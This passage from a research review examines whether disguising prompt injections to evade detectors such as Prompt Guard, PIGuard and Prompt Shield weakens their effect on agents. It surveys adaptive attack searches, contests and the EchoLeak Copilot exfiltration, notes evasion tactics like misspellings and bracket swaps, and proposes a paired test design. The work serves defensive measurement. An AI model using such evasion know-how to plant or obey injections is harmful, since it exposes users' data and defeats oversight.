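The model also gets more help in these experiments than an injection could usually provide. Many of the ciphers come with decoding instructions, and one of the ten prompts tells the model to decode everything first. Several prompts also present the answer options in plain text, so a model that has recovered only part of the question may still pick the right one. In some jailbreaks, the attacker writes part of the system prompt or the beginning of the model's reply. An attacker who controls only a document can't do either, and the detector could catch any decoding instructions in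 it.

However, an injected task may be much simpler. In a typical successful attack in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the agent read an email thread, then sent an email with the attacker's address added. A short tool call like this may need less ability than a long technical answer, so an obfuscated injection might keep more of its effect than the jailbreak tax suggests. This is an inference, because none of these studies compares the two kinds of task under the same obfuscation.

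*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) offers some indirect support for this. When an injected instruction arrived through a robot's observations, the model controlling the robot struggled to sustain a sequence of four actions, and simpler goals worked better. One attack that arrived with the task instructions was an exception, succeeding in 60% of runs for both the simpler goal and the four-action one. However, this comparison is between goals of different complexity, so it doesn't measure the effect of obfuscating the same goal.

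Short payloads can also be less tolerant of errors. A model that misreads one word of a biology question may still choose the right answer, but misreading one character of an email address sends the message to the wrong place. *Divide and Inject* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent performs the correct action on the correct target, but the content only has to be clearly related to what the attacker asked for. Under a rule like this, obfuscation that garbles the topic of a message might do little harm to the attack, while the same amount of garbling in the address would make the attack fail.

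An injection that fails to achieve the attacker's goal can still disrupt the agent's work. WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, separately counts attacks that divert the agent from the user's task and attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the first count as its measure of attack success. An obfuscated instruction that the model only partly decodes might divert the agent without achieving the attacker's goal, so the measured loss of effectiveness from obfuscation would depend on which count a researcher chose.

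## Attacks adjusted against the detector and the model together

In the rewriting experiment with the Qwen models, the researcher chose each paraphrase by its detector score alone, and more than 80% of them failed on the target model. An attacker who can also see what the target model does would drop any version that the detector blocks or that fails on the target model, and keep revising the rest. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker revises it in response to feedback from the defence.

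### The best attack that gets past the detector

Take a single payload. Let s(x) be the probability that the target model carries it out after reading text x, and let d(x) be the detector's score for that text. With no detector, the attacker wants the text with the highest s(x). A detector with threshold t lets through only texts that score below t, so the best success rate the attacker can reach is

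max s(x) over all texts x with d(x) < t

An attacker who must evade the detector has fewer texts to choose from, so their highest possible success rate can't exceed the maximum over all texts, but it can equal it. If just one of the most effective texts scores below the detector's threshold, the detector doesn't reduce a well-informed attacker's success rate, no matter how many other texts it blocks. The Boundary Point attack came close to this in Anthropic's tests, where it evaded the classifiers while the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy.

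How much an attack's success rate falls when it has to evade a detector depends on what the detector responds to. Suppose the best version of the "marigold" injection works 90% of the time and opens with a phrase that is common in known attacks, which the detector recognises. If the injection still works 89% of the time without the phrase, evading the detector lowers the success rate by only one percentage point. Now suppose the detector instead flags any request for a particular word at the end of a summary. The attack needs that request, so the attacker has to disguise it, and the best disguised version might work only 20% of the time, a drop of 70 points.

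A detector that looks for the content an attack needs to work is hard to build, because harmless text often contains it too. Office email is full of requests to send something to someone, so a detector that flagged them all would block much of the inbox. A detector that looks for the typical wording of known attacks raises fewer false alarms, but an attacker can often change the wording.

In practice, nobody knows the best attack, so researchers compare a starting payload with whatever their search finds. If the starting payload was weak, the search can make it both harder to detect and more effective. This is consistent with the limit, which applies to the best possible text, not to the starting payload. A failed search is only weak evidence in a detector's favour, because a longer or better search might have found a text that evades the detector and works on the model.

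### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers had already run into this problem with adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting such images, using one standard collection of handwritten digits and another of small colour pictures of objects.

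Two of the methods trained a neural network to recognise altered images. When the attacker didn't know about the detector, these methods caught 98.5% and 98% of the altered digits. Carlini and Wagner then assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector. Where the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into a function that treated "altered" as one more label. They then searched for images that this function would assign the attacker's chosen label, because any such image fooled both networks.

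The attack succeeded every time against both methods. On average, its changes had to be only about 10% larger than with no detector for the digits, and less than 5% larger for the object pictures. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten methods gave no extra protection, three gave only a little, and two helped only on the simpler images.

These figures don't carry over to prompt injection. Someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel by a tiny amount and only has to cause a wrong label. Someone writing a prompt injection has to change whole characters or words, and the target model must still understand the text and act on it. But the experiment does show that a high detection rate against attackers who ignore the detector is weak evidence that it will catch those who take it into account. Carlini and Wagner also found that an obvious but poorly chosen goal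 for the attacker's search often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

### Four prompt-injection detectors under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Carlini co-wrote in October 2025, applies the same approach to 12 defences for language models. Four of them are detectors: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The researchers put each detector in front of agents in AgentDojo and used 80 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal.

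A language model wrote the injections and revised them after each attempt, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. It received the detector's score and verdict, the target model's output, and a second language model's rating of how close the attempt had come to succeeding. Real attackers may get much less feedback. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a verdict, and someone who emails an injection to a stranger's assistant may get no response at all.

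The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model. The standard attack is a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo, and the last column gives the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

| Detector | Standard attack | Search | Median attempts to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
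| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The search percentages measure end-to-end success per scenario, not per attempt: a scenario counts as a success if at least one text passed the detector and achieved the attacker's goal. When the search succeeded against Protect AI's detector, it had typically failed 29 times first. A 90% rate here is compatible with a very low success rate for individual texts, so it can't be compared directly with the roughly 15% rate for rewritten attacks in the Qwen experiment.

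Three of the detectors lowered the attacker's success rate by between 6 and 10 percentage points and required some extra attempts. The search also improved on a weak starting attack. The standard attack worked in 30% of scenarios with no detector, and the search reached 94% with Prompt Guard in place.

PIGuard held up best. The standard attack never succeeded against it, but the search did in 71% of scenarios. Some of its resistance may come from strictness, since the agent completed only 39% of user tasks with PIGuard, down from 74% without a detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* leaves open whether the detectors would stay as robust with an acceptable false-alarm rate. But strictness can't be the whole explanation, because Protect AI's detector reduced task completion by the same amount and stopped far fewer attacks. PIGuard may also respond to features that are harder to remove from an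 attack while keeping it effective.

The results varied with the target model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector, 75% with Prompt Guard and 49% with PIGuard. With Protect AI's detector it succeeded in 81%, which seems to contradict the rule that adding a detector can't raise the highest success rate an attacker can achieve. But the researchers excluded some scenarios for that detector because it had wrongly flagged the data the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and removed it. The search's results also varied a lot between runs, and the researchers ran it only once per scenario.

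The search tried encodings, misspellings and foreign languages, but the successful texts printed in the paper for the four detectors are all in readable English. Most present the attacker's request as a routine step in the user's own task. The paper adds that it would be hard for detectors to flag such texts out of context without blocking much more harmless material. These examples show that an attacker can often evade a detector without making the payload harder for the target model to read. In that case P(recover) stays close to 1, and any loss of attack success has to come from the model being less likely to obey. The examples are too few to show that encoded attacks did worse.

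### A contest with human attackers

The researchers also ran a contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants submitted one text at a time, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether the attack had worked. The organisers didn't tell them that a defence might be in place. They beat every challenge, and the paper reports 123 successful injections against detectors even in what it calls the strictest setting.

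The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, including some with other kinds of defence. At least one participant succeeded in every one of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred of them could try each scenario while the search had one run. But the best participant among those who attempted all 29 scenarios also beat the search, succeeding in 75%.

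For Prompt Guard and Protect AI, the organisers ran the same task with and without the detector. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% succeeded with it. Across the two detectors, the success rate was higher with the detector in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

Blocking some texts can't make the others work better, so participants must have submitted different texts in the two conditions. Perhaps more skilled people attempted the defended version, or participants had already refined their attacks elsewhere. According to the paper, beginners and people who spam submissions can distort such averages. The share of contest entries that succeed is therefore a poor measure of how much harder a detector makes an attack.

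### When a text passes the detector but no longer works

A search for injections that both evade the detector and work on the model can fail because nothing it finds passes the detector, or because the texts that pass no longer work. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) reports both kinds of failure for agents that analyse unknown programs. Such an agent uses a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into something like source code. An injection stored in the program makes the agent report behaviour the program doesn't have.

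The target model was Qwen3-8B, and all 20 starting attacks deceived it. The detector, a small classifier built on Qwen3-1.7B, could read either a list of the program's text strings or its decompiled code.

In one setting, the detector read the list and classified all 20 programs as benign, and 18 of the injections worked. The attackers had kept the injection out of the list, so the detector had nothing suspicious to read, while the target model received the full injection in the decompiled code. Like the network monitors of 1998, the detector was examining a different copy of the message. Crawford and McClure describe this setting as practically equivalent to a search with no detector. The two failures had nothing to do with detection, since in both the model found its analysis inconclusive and tried to run the decompiler again.

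In another setting, the detector received the same decompiled code as the target model. The search found an injection that passed the detector and worked on the target model for 13 of the 20 programs. Crawford and McClure don't say whether the attacks on the other seven failed against the detector or the target model.

A related test shows more clearly why some attacks failed. It used the 16 programs with a single function and also let the search choose what the agent should falsely report. Again, 13 attacks passed the detector and deceived the model. In the other three cases, the search found text that passed the detector but didn't deceive the model.

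These numbers don't measure how much disguise weakened the attacks. When run on decompiled code, the detector flagged only 15 of the 24 functions that contained the starting attacks, so some of the successful injections may have needed little or no disguise. A longer search might also have made some of the failed injections succeed.

The paper contradicts itself on a third result, for a detector that reads the list with the injection visible in it. The results section first says the search met both aims for all 20 programs, then says it failed for two of the 16 single-function ones. The methods section says that no setting the researchers tried produced an injection that got past the detector.

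A simpler test in the same paper measures payload degradation directly. The starting attacks imitated the markers that separate turns in a conversation, and Crawford and McClure considered a filter that looks for the bracket style used in those markers. Switching to another bracket style got all 20 attacks past this filter. The number that worked fell from 20 to 8 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 13 to 10 on OSS-120B, a larger model.

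Crawford and McClure suggest that the attacks lost less effectiveness on OSS-120B because its own markers have a different format, so it was already reading the imitations as ordinary text. If so, the filter responded to a feature that the attack largely needed on Qwen3-8B but mostly did not need on OSS-120B. The effectiveness an attack loses by evading a detector would then depend on both the detector and the target model. The larger model may also be better at recognising unfamiliar markers, and the starting attacks had been tuned to Qwen3-8B, so they had more effectiveness to lose there.

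Altering the programs would help the attacker even with the large drop on Qwen3-8B. The simple filter would have blocked all the original attacks because they contain the brackets it searches for, so end-to-end success rose from zero to 8 in 20. This gain applies only to the simple filter, since the trained classifier still flagged all 20 altered programs when run on the list of strings.

### An email contest that recorded every stage

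The largest set of adaptive attacks that records results for the detector and the model separately comes from another contest. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated email assistant that could search an inbox, summarise messages and send email. Participants tried to write an email that would make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 distinct texts.

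The target models were Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. The organisers used three detectors: Microsoft's Prompt Shield, a general language model prompted to judge emails, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that outside text has changed its task. A fourth defence, spotlighting, doesn't block anything but marks the emails as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in them. Some challenges combined all the defences.

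Participants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked. After each attempt, they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a detector had flagged it, whether the model had called the email tool, and whether the address and content were right. They didn't see the model's reply.

The organisers recorded what the model did even when a detector had flagged the email, so the data show whether the attack worked for both caught and missed emails. The table shows results from the first phase, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

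| Stage reached | Detector flagged the email | Detector passed the email |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retrieved by the assistant | 183,000 | 180,000 |
| Model called the email tool | 34,000 (18.6%) | 7,200 (4.0%) |
| Address also correct | 28,600 (15.6%) | 6,100 (3.4%) |
| Content also correct | 21,400 (11.7%) | 3,000 (1.7%) |

Half of all retrieved emails evaded detection. About 4% of the undetected emails made the model call the tool, and fewer than 2% achieved the full goal. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded end to end.

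Flagged emails were more than four times as likely as undetected ones to trigger the tool. In the Qwen experiment, flagged and undetected attacks worked about equally often. Because detection and success were related for the emails, multiplying their overall rates of evasion and success doesn't give the share that did both. Among the retrieved emails, 49.6% evaded detection and 11.3% triggered the tool. Multiplying these rates gives 5.6%, almost three times the actual share of 2.0%.

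Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attacker's goal. They may well be right, but some of the gap has other causes. The spotlighting challenges, 8 of the 40 in the first phase, had no detector running, so the organisers counted every email in them as undetected. With longer inboxes, almost no attacks on Phi-3 worked in these challenges. Participants also sent some harmless emails to see how the defences reacted, and these would tend to pass the detector and do nothing.

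These two groups are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if none of their emails triggered the tool, they would have to make up more than three-quarters of the undetected emails for the rest to match the flagged emails' 18.6% rate.

The way participants worked may matter more. One top team wrote that its first breakthrough always came from finding a text that reliably triggered a tool call. A team with such a text will probably submit many variations until one gets past the detector, and each variation the detector catches counts as another flagged email that would have worked. The flagged column may therefore contain many near-copies of strong attacks, while the undetected column contains more early attempts.

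The two columns also contain different emails, not plain and obfuscated versions of the same payload. Of the undetected submissions, 96% failed to trigger the action, but that figure doesn't show how many of them would have triggered it in plain form.

### What persistent teams achieved

The share of submissions that succeed is also a poor guide to whether a team that keeps trying will succeed. In the contest's most complex inbox scenario, the attacker had to steal a figure from another email. With GPT-4o-mini as the target, 60% of the teams that attempted the version defended by Prompt Shield eventually succeeded. The share was 44% against TaskTracker, 32% against the language-model judge and 17% against all defences combined.

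Across all scenarios, teams that beat Prompt Shield made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, while teams that beat the judge made an average of 506. The spread is wide, so a few teams with very many attempts probably raised both averages.

The judge was instructed to look for anything in an email that aimed to change what the assistant did. An injection can often avoid the surface patterns that a text classifier learns, but it can hardly avoid trying to change the assistant's behaviour. This fits the idea that evasion weakens an attack more when the detector responds to what the attack needs. But the judge was also stricter. Of 1,000 real workplace emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, it flagged 5% and Prompt Shield flagged none. All the defences together flagged 10%, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too high for normal use.

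In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier successful attacks. No submission then beat all the defences combined on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed several defences at once, so the result can't be credited to any one of them. This phase was also shorter and had fewer teams. The result shows only that these teams didn't find a working attack in five weeks, not that none exists.

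Attacks that people wrote for the contest's models sometimes worked on other models too. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them unchanged, 58% made GPT-4o call the tool, compared with 47% for GPT-5 mini and 23% for GPT-5 set to high reasoning. An attacker who can't get feedback from the real target may therefore be able to practise on a different model, though with a lower chance of success.

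### Misspellings that seemed to help

One of the top teams in the second phase reported that light obfuscation "significantly increased the success rate" of its attacks on both target models. The team deleted occasional characters, added extra spaces and misspelled important words. This result counts against the assumption that obfuscation always weakens a payload.

The recollection includes no figures, however, and "success rate" could mean more than one thing. If the team meant the share of emails that passed the detector and triggered the tool, the misspellings may only have helped with evasion. If it meant the share that triggered the tool regardless of detection, the payload itself became more effective.

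The second reading is plausible because developers train models to resist injections, and that training may work best on typical wording. A misspelling that the model can easily correct would barely lower P(recover), but it could raise P(obey) by making the text look less like a known attack. The starting payload was also unlikely to be the best possible one, so some changes could have made it more effective. In Dorzhiev's robot experiment, a garbled voice transcription similarly worked more often than the clean written version.

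Another top team found that the models carried out some misspelled commands. It also reported that complex attacks evaded detection better but succeeded less often, the usual trade-off. But it also lists as a key finding that complex injections were easier to detect, so its account is hard to rely on. A third team found that prompts ending in another language were highly effective against GPT-4o-mini. None of these reports compares the same payload with and without the change.

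### One success against a real product

All these experiments used simulated applications, but researchers have also shown that an injection can get past the detector in a commercial product and still work. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. A single crafted email could make it leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack had to evade Microsoft's injection classifier and then get around other safeguards, including one that removed links from the assistant's output.

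The security company Aim Labs discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its servers in May. The flaw was disclosed publicly on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw against a real victim, so this was a demonstration by researchers.

EchoLeak shows that a text can evade a production classifier without being too distorted to work. But a disclosure like Aim Labs' doesn't establish a success rate, because it doesn't report the number of attempts. Researchers also have little reason to publish attempts that evaded the classifier but had no effect on the model, and those are needed to estimate how often undetected attacks fail.

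## How to design a test that measures payload degradation

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) comes close to fully measuring payload degradation in its Qwen experiment, but it runs the rewritten payloads on only one small model and doesn't separately check that they still contain the instruction. Fixing these problems mostly takes extra runs and careful record-keeping.

### The paired design

The test starts with payloads that each instruct the model to take a marker action, a harmless action that a program can recognise in the record of a run. The marker can be a word in the reply, like "marigold", or a call to a tool that only logs the request. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds to test DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for running agents. The simulated tools for sending email, running commands and transferring money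 did nothing except write each call to a local file.

The test should report results separately for the two kinds of marker. In the DeepSeek Harness runs, a language model judge counted 35.7% of the attacks that only asked for certain text as full successes, but just 2.5% of those that required a tool call.

A test payload can be worded like a real attack and still do no damage. The wording matters because Prompt Guard 2 86M reacts mainly to harmful wording. It might pass a request for the word "marigold" even in plain form, in which case obfuscation could not improve evasion. A request to email a client list to an outside address is a fairer test, and it is harmless if the list is fictional and the email tool only logs messages without sending them.

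For each payload, the tester then does the following:

1. Place the plain version in a document, and place each obfuscated version at the same point in a copy of that document.
2. Run every version on the target model with the detector off, and record whether the marker action occurs.
3. Give the detector exactly the same inputs, at a threshold fixed in advance, and record its scores.
4. Join the two records, so that every text has a verdict and an outcome.

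The surrounding document has to stay the same because it affects the detector's score. Biswas gave Protect AI v2 a set of innocuously worded injections, which scored an average of 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside a document. Length didn't explain the drop, since the instructions scored 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary text around them but 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding. A detector's verdict on a bare payload is therefore a poor guide to its verdict on the same payload in an email.

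The file format can matter just as much. In the DeepSeek Harness tests, instructions in hidden Unicode characters never worked when the researchers supplied the carrier as text. When they built real files and extracted the contents, 25.5% worked, according to a rule-based judge. The test should therefore use the product's own file reader.

Running every payload with the detector off, not only those it misses, keeps the samples large enough to compare. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Hidden in Memory* when testing attacks that plant a false memory in an assistant to influence later conversations. In one subset of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the false memories, too few to measure their effect. They therefore tested the later stages separately, with equal samples for each model, and also reported the end-to-end rates.

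The test should use the product's own detector, because a simplified copy can mislead. This happened in Dorzhiev's robot tests, until the real filter brought the bypass rate down to 10.2%. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Its attacks make false claims that could change the outcome of an agent's task, such as the size of an authorised refund. The researchers rewrote them to evade a detector built for the purpose, and its detection rate for false claims about the current state of affairs fell from 66.3% to 31.9%. But when DRIFT, a different defence that removes suspected injections, screened the agent's tool outputs, the share of these attacks that worked fell slightly, from 12.2% to 9.8%.

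Either DRIFT kept catching the rewritten attacks or the rewriting had weakened them. To tell which, a tester needs to run the attacks without a defence as well, as Zhang, Bertran and colleagues did. They also kept a rewrite only if it could still justify the harmful action by itself, a kind of check that Biswas's experiment lacked.

The tester should set the threshold on harmless text of the kind the product handles. Biswas set it on short prompts, then applied it to documents. One detector, a general Qwen model instructed to look for injections, ranked injections that change the form of a reply well above harmless documents (AUROC 0.909) but missed 80.5% of those injections. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks while still flagging few harmless documents.

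The log should also show how much of each input the detector processed. Biswas cut inputs off at 512 tokens and put the injections at the end, so the detector would not have received the attack in any longer document.

### Runs that explain the failures

The paired runs measure how far success falls, but they need some additional runs to explain why.

The test should also run each document without an injection, in case the model performs the marker action by itself. In *Poisoned Skills* (2026), which tests attacks hidden in the instruction files that agents load for particular tasks, the success rate in such control runs averaged 0.5%. Control results can vary widely between models. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran agents on two small Qwen models. Without any attack or defence, Qwen2.5-1.5B took unauthorised actions in 40%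 of runs, while Qwen2.5-7B took none. The researchers therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model proposed the specific action the attacker wanted.

Another set of harmless documents should contain obfuscated text that isn't an attack, such as an encoded attachment or a paragraph in another language. A detector that flags these is reacting to the form of the text, and would raise false alarms wherever that form is common. Gupta and Tembey similarly compared attacks with 1,000 harmless inputs built from the same templates.

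A comprehension check helps show why a payload failed. In a separate session, the tester gives the target model the obfuscated text and asks it to write out the instruction. The tester can also put the same obfuscated instruction in the user's message. If the model follows the instruction there but not in a document, it can read and perform the instruction but probably doesn't accept the document's authority.

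The model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. Gupta and Tembey cite a 2026 analysis of 634 agent turns that contained an injection. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A remark that a document looks suspicious therefore doesn't show that the attack failed.

Every run needs a second score for whether the model completed the user's task. Heavy obfuscation could confuse the model so much that it does nothing useful, which is different from ignoring the injection and writing a good summary.

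### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 400 payloads. With the detector off, 160 of them (40%) work in plain form and 60 (15%) work after obfuscation. The payload degradation is 25 percentage points. As a share of the original success, it is

(160 − 60) / 160 = 62.5%

so the obfuscated payloads retain 37.5% of the plain payloads' success. The detector passes 20% of the plain texts and 90% of the obfuscated ones. If passing the detector and working on the model are independent, the joined records look like this:

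| Outcome | Plain | Obfuscated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed and worked | 32 | 54 |
| Passed but failed | 48 | 306 |
| Caught, would have worked | 128 | 6 |
| Caught, would have failed | 192 | 34 |

The end-to-end success rate rises from 8% to 13.5%, a factor of about 1.7, although the evasion rate rises by a factor of 4.5.

A tester who joins the records doesn't have to assume independence. From the totals alone, the end-to-end rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20% for the plain payloads and from 5% to 15% for the obfuscated ones, so the tester couldn't tell whether obfuscation had helped.

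Suppose the model can write out 220 of the 400 obfuscated instructions when asked. If those worked as often as plain payloads do, there would be 88 successes (40% of 220). There were only 60, so obfuscation seems to have also made the model less likely to act on instructions it could read. But asking the model to decode a text hints that the text is encoded, and the original runs gave no such hint. If the model decoded only 150 of the instructions in those runs, its failure to decode the rest would explain the whole drop, since 40% of 150 is 60.

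### When obfuscation helps the attacker

The same quantities give a break-even rule. Let e be the evasion rate and s the attack success rate with the detector off, for plain and obfuscated payloads. If passing and success are independent, obfuscation raises the end-to-end rate when

e(obfuscated) × s(obfuscated) > e(plain) × s(plain)

Dividing both sides by e(obfuscated) × s(plain) gives

s(obfuscated) / s(plain) > e(plain) / e(obfuscated)

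The left side is the share of success that the payloads retain, here 0.375. The right side is the evasion rate of the plain payloads divided by that of the obfuscated ones, here 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.222. The left side is larger, so obfuscation helps this attacker, and it would still help if only 36 of the 400 obfuscated payloads worked. If passing the detector and succeeding are not independent, the rule still holds when s is the success rate among the texts that passed.

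The better a detector is at catching plain attacks, the more payload degradation an attacker can accept in exchange for evading it. If the detector in the example had passed 60% of the plain texts instead of 20%, the break-even point would be 0.667, and the same obfuscation would leave the attacker worse off. A filter that blocks every plain attack, like Crawford and McClure's bracket filter, has a break-even point of zero.

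Biswas's rewritten attacks retained too little of the original success rate to break even. They retained 0.40 against Prompt Guard 2 86M, where the break-even point was 0.60, and 0.51 against Protect AI v2, where it was 0.75. These calculations assume that the original attacks' evasion and success were independent.

The rule describes an attacker who obfuscates every payload. To account for one who obfuscates selectively, the tester should also count the payloads that have at least one version that both evades the detector and works on the target model.

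The retained share can differ so much between target models that an average is of little use. In *Poisoned Skills*, the same payloads had an average success rate of 44.8% in plain form, 43.4% with zero-width characters and 30.1% in a phonetic version. The table shows the phonetic version's results on four of the models.

| Model | Plain | Phonetic | Success retained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma | 68.9% | 69.3% | 101% |
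| Mistral | 59.3% | 36.7% | 62% |
| Llama | 31.9% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Phi-4 | 22.6% | 1.5% | 7% |

The average loss was about a third, but the models varied widely. Llama almost entirely stopped following the payloads, while Gemma was unaffected. If the detector from the worked example screened each model's input, the phonetic version would help an attacker against Gemma and Mistral but not against Llama or Phi-4.

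### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the end-to-end rates of 8% and 13.5%, an attacker who makes ten attempts would succeed at least once about 57% of the time with plain payloads and 77% with obfuscated ones.

This calculation applies to an attacker who sends ten different payloads with the same aim, drawn at random from a large collection like the one in the test. It doesn't apply to sending the same text ten times, because a classifier gives identical text the same score every time and will block all ten copies if it blocks the first. The success rate from resending one text therefore can't exceed the evasion rate.

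How close it gets to that limit depends on how much the model's behaviour varies between runs. At one extreme, every payload of the same type has the same chance of working in each run (40% for plain payloads, 15% for obfuscated ones). At the other, each payload either always works or never does.

| Attacker's method | Plain | Obfuscated |
|---|---:|---:|
| One attempt | 8% | 13.5% |
| Ten different payloads | 57% | 77% |
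| One text ten times, outcome varies freely | 20% | 72% |
| One text ten times, outcome never varies | 8% | 13.5% |

Real models are somewhere between the last two rows. Aljumaily and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B followed an injected instruction to make a harmless tool call. The most effective wording worked in half of the attempts. They estimate that the model would comply at least once 99.6% of the time over ten independent attempts, but 93.6% of the time if a single prompt were resent ten times. They also call repeated attempts "close to independent", but they took only two samples of each prompt, which is little evidence of how ten would behave.

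Their larger experiment, which used 13 tasks and let the attacker choose the best of several standard wordings, has a clearer result. The table shows the attacker's success against Qwen2.5-7B. Its last column is calculated on the false assumption that every attempt has the average success rate.

| Defence | One attempt | Three | Ten | Ten, from the average rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warning in the prompt | 77% | 83% | 85% | nearly 100% |
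| Warning and spotlighting | 44% | 52% | 60% | 99.7% |
| Program that checks tool calls | 23% | 23% | 23% | 93% |

Aljumaily and colleagues calculated the ten-attempt figures from each task's success rate, assuming repeated attempts at the same task were independent. The figures level off only because the tasks differ. Against the program that checks tool calls, the attack always worked on three tasks and never on the other ten, so trying again made no difference. Calculating from the average success rate would overstate how much repeated attempts help.

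A tester should run each text several times, calculate the result of repeated attempts separately for each payload, and then average across payloads. This covers an attacker who repeats the same texts, but not one who adapts.

Repeats are also a poor substitute for more payloads. With n payloads and m runs of each, the variance of the estimated success rate is roughly

B / n + W / (n × m)

where B is the variation between payloads and W the variation between runs of the same payload. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Dorzhiev ran the robot tests with the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, set to zero. That makes W small, so most of the repeats probably added little information.

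### How many payloads are enough?

Because every payload runs in both forms, a paired significance test can use information that is lost in two separate percentages. McNemar's test uses only the payloads whose outcome changed between the two forms.

Suppose that 45 of the 400 payloads in the example worked in both forms, 115 worked only in plain form, and 15 worked only after obfuscation. If obfuscation had no effect, the 130 payloads that worked in only one form should split about evenly, and a split of 115 to 15 would almost never occur by chance. The 95% interval for the drop in success is about 20 to 30 percentage points, or 53% to 70% of the original success. The result is much less certain when far fewer payloads change. If eight stopped working after obfuscation and two started, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

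Obfuscation might have strengthened the 15 payloads that worked only when obfuscated, or the model's behaviour might have varied between runs. Running the plain versions a second time shows how many outcomes change between runs of the same payload.

*Beyond Instruction Override* shows the value of pairing, or testing both conditions on the same cases. Attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence (95% interval 13.3% to 21.1%) and 15.6% of the time with spotlighting (12.0% to 19.4%). These intervals overlap almost completely, but the interval for the paired difference was a drop of 0.6 to 2.3 points, which indicates a small but fairly clear effect from spotlighting.

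To get these intervals, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues repeatedly resampled their 90 cases at random, keeping all the attacks on each case together. Treating all 7,165 attack runs as independent would have narrowed the interval from about four points either way to less than one. Variants of one payload, or attacks on one task, tend to succeed or fail together, so the tester should resample them as a group.

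A result of zero successes also needs a confidence interval. If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance of no success in 30 independent trials is (1 − p)^30. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 9.5%, so 30 failures are compatible with an attack that works nearly one time in ten. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 trials without a success.

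Those trials have to be independent. Aljumaily and colleagues report no successes in 156 attacks on Qwen2.5-7B protected by spotlighting and a detector, with an interval from 0% to 2% for the success rate. But the attacks covered only 13 tasks. If each task counts as one trial, the true success rate across similar tasks could be as high as about 21%.

The way the tester chooses payloads can also make them appear to degrade when they haven't. Testers may keep only the payloads that worked in a first run, because the success rate of payloads that rarely work in plain form can't fall much. If every payload has a 50% chance of working, the selected ones have a success rate of 100% in the first run and about 50% in the next, even if nobody alters them. The tester can avoid this by using the first run only to choose payloads, then running the plain versions again to get a baseline.

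A related error is to choose the best of a dozen types of obfuscation and report its result from the same data. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured a similar bias in tests of safety routers, programs that choose which model should answer each request. Researchers often compare a router with whichever single model did best on the test itself. On one collection of harmful requests, picking the model this way lowered its apparent rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points when the training and test requests were similar, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when the test requests came from new categories. A tester should choose the obfuscation on one set of payloads and measure it on another, preferably with different kinds of payload.

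### Scoring errors

Even with enough payloads, unreliable scoring can make the estimate wrong. Suppose a judge in the worked example mistakes 5% of failures for successes. It would count 172 plain successes instead of 160, and 77 obfuscated ones instead of 60, because more of the obfuscated attacks failed. The measured degradation would drop from 62.5% to 55%. If the judge also overlooks successes whose output is slightly garbled, it will miss more of them in the obfuscated runs, which raises the estimate.

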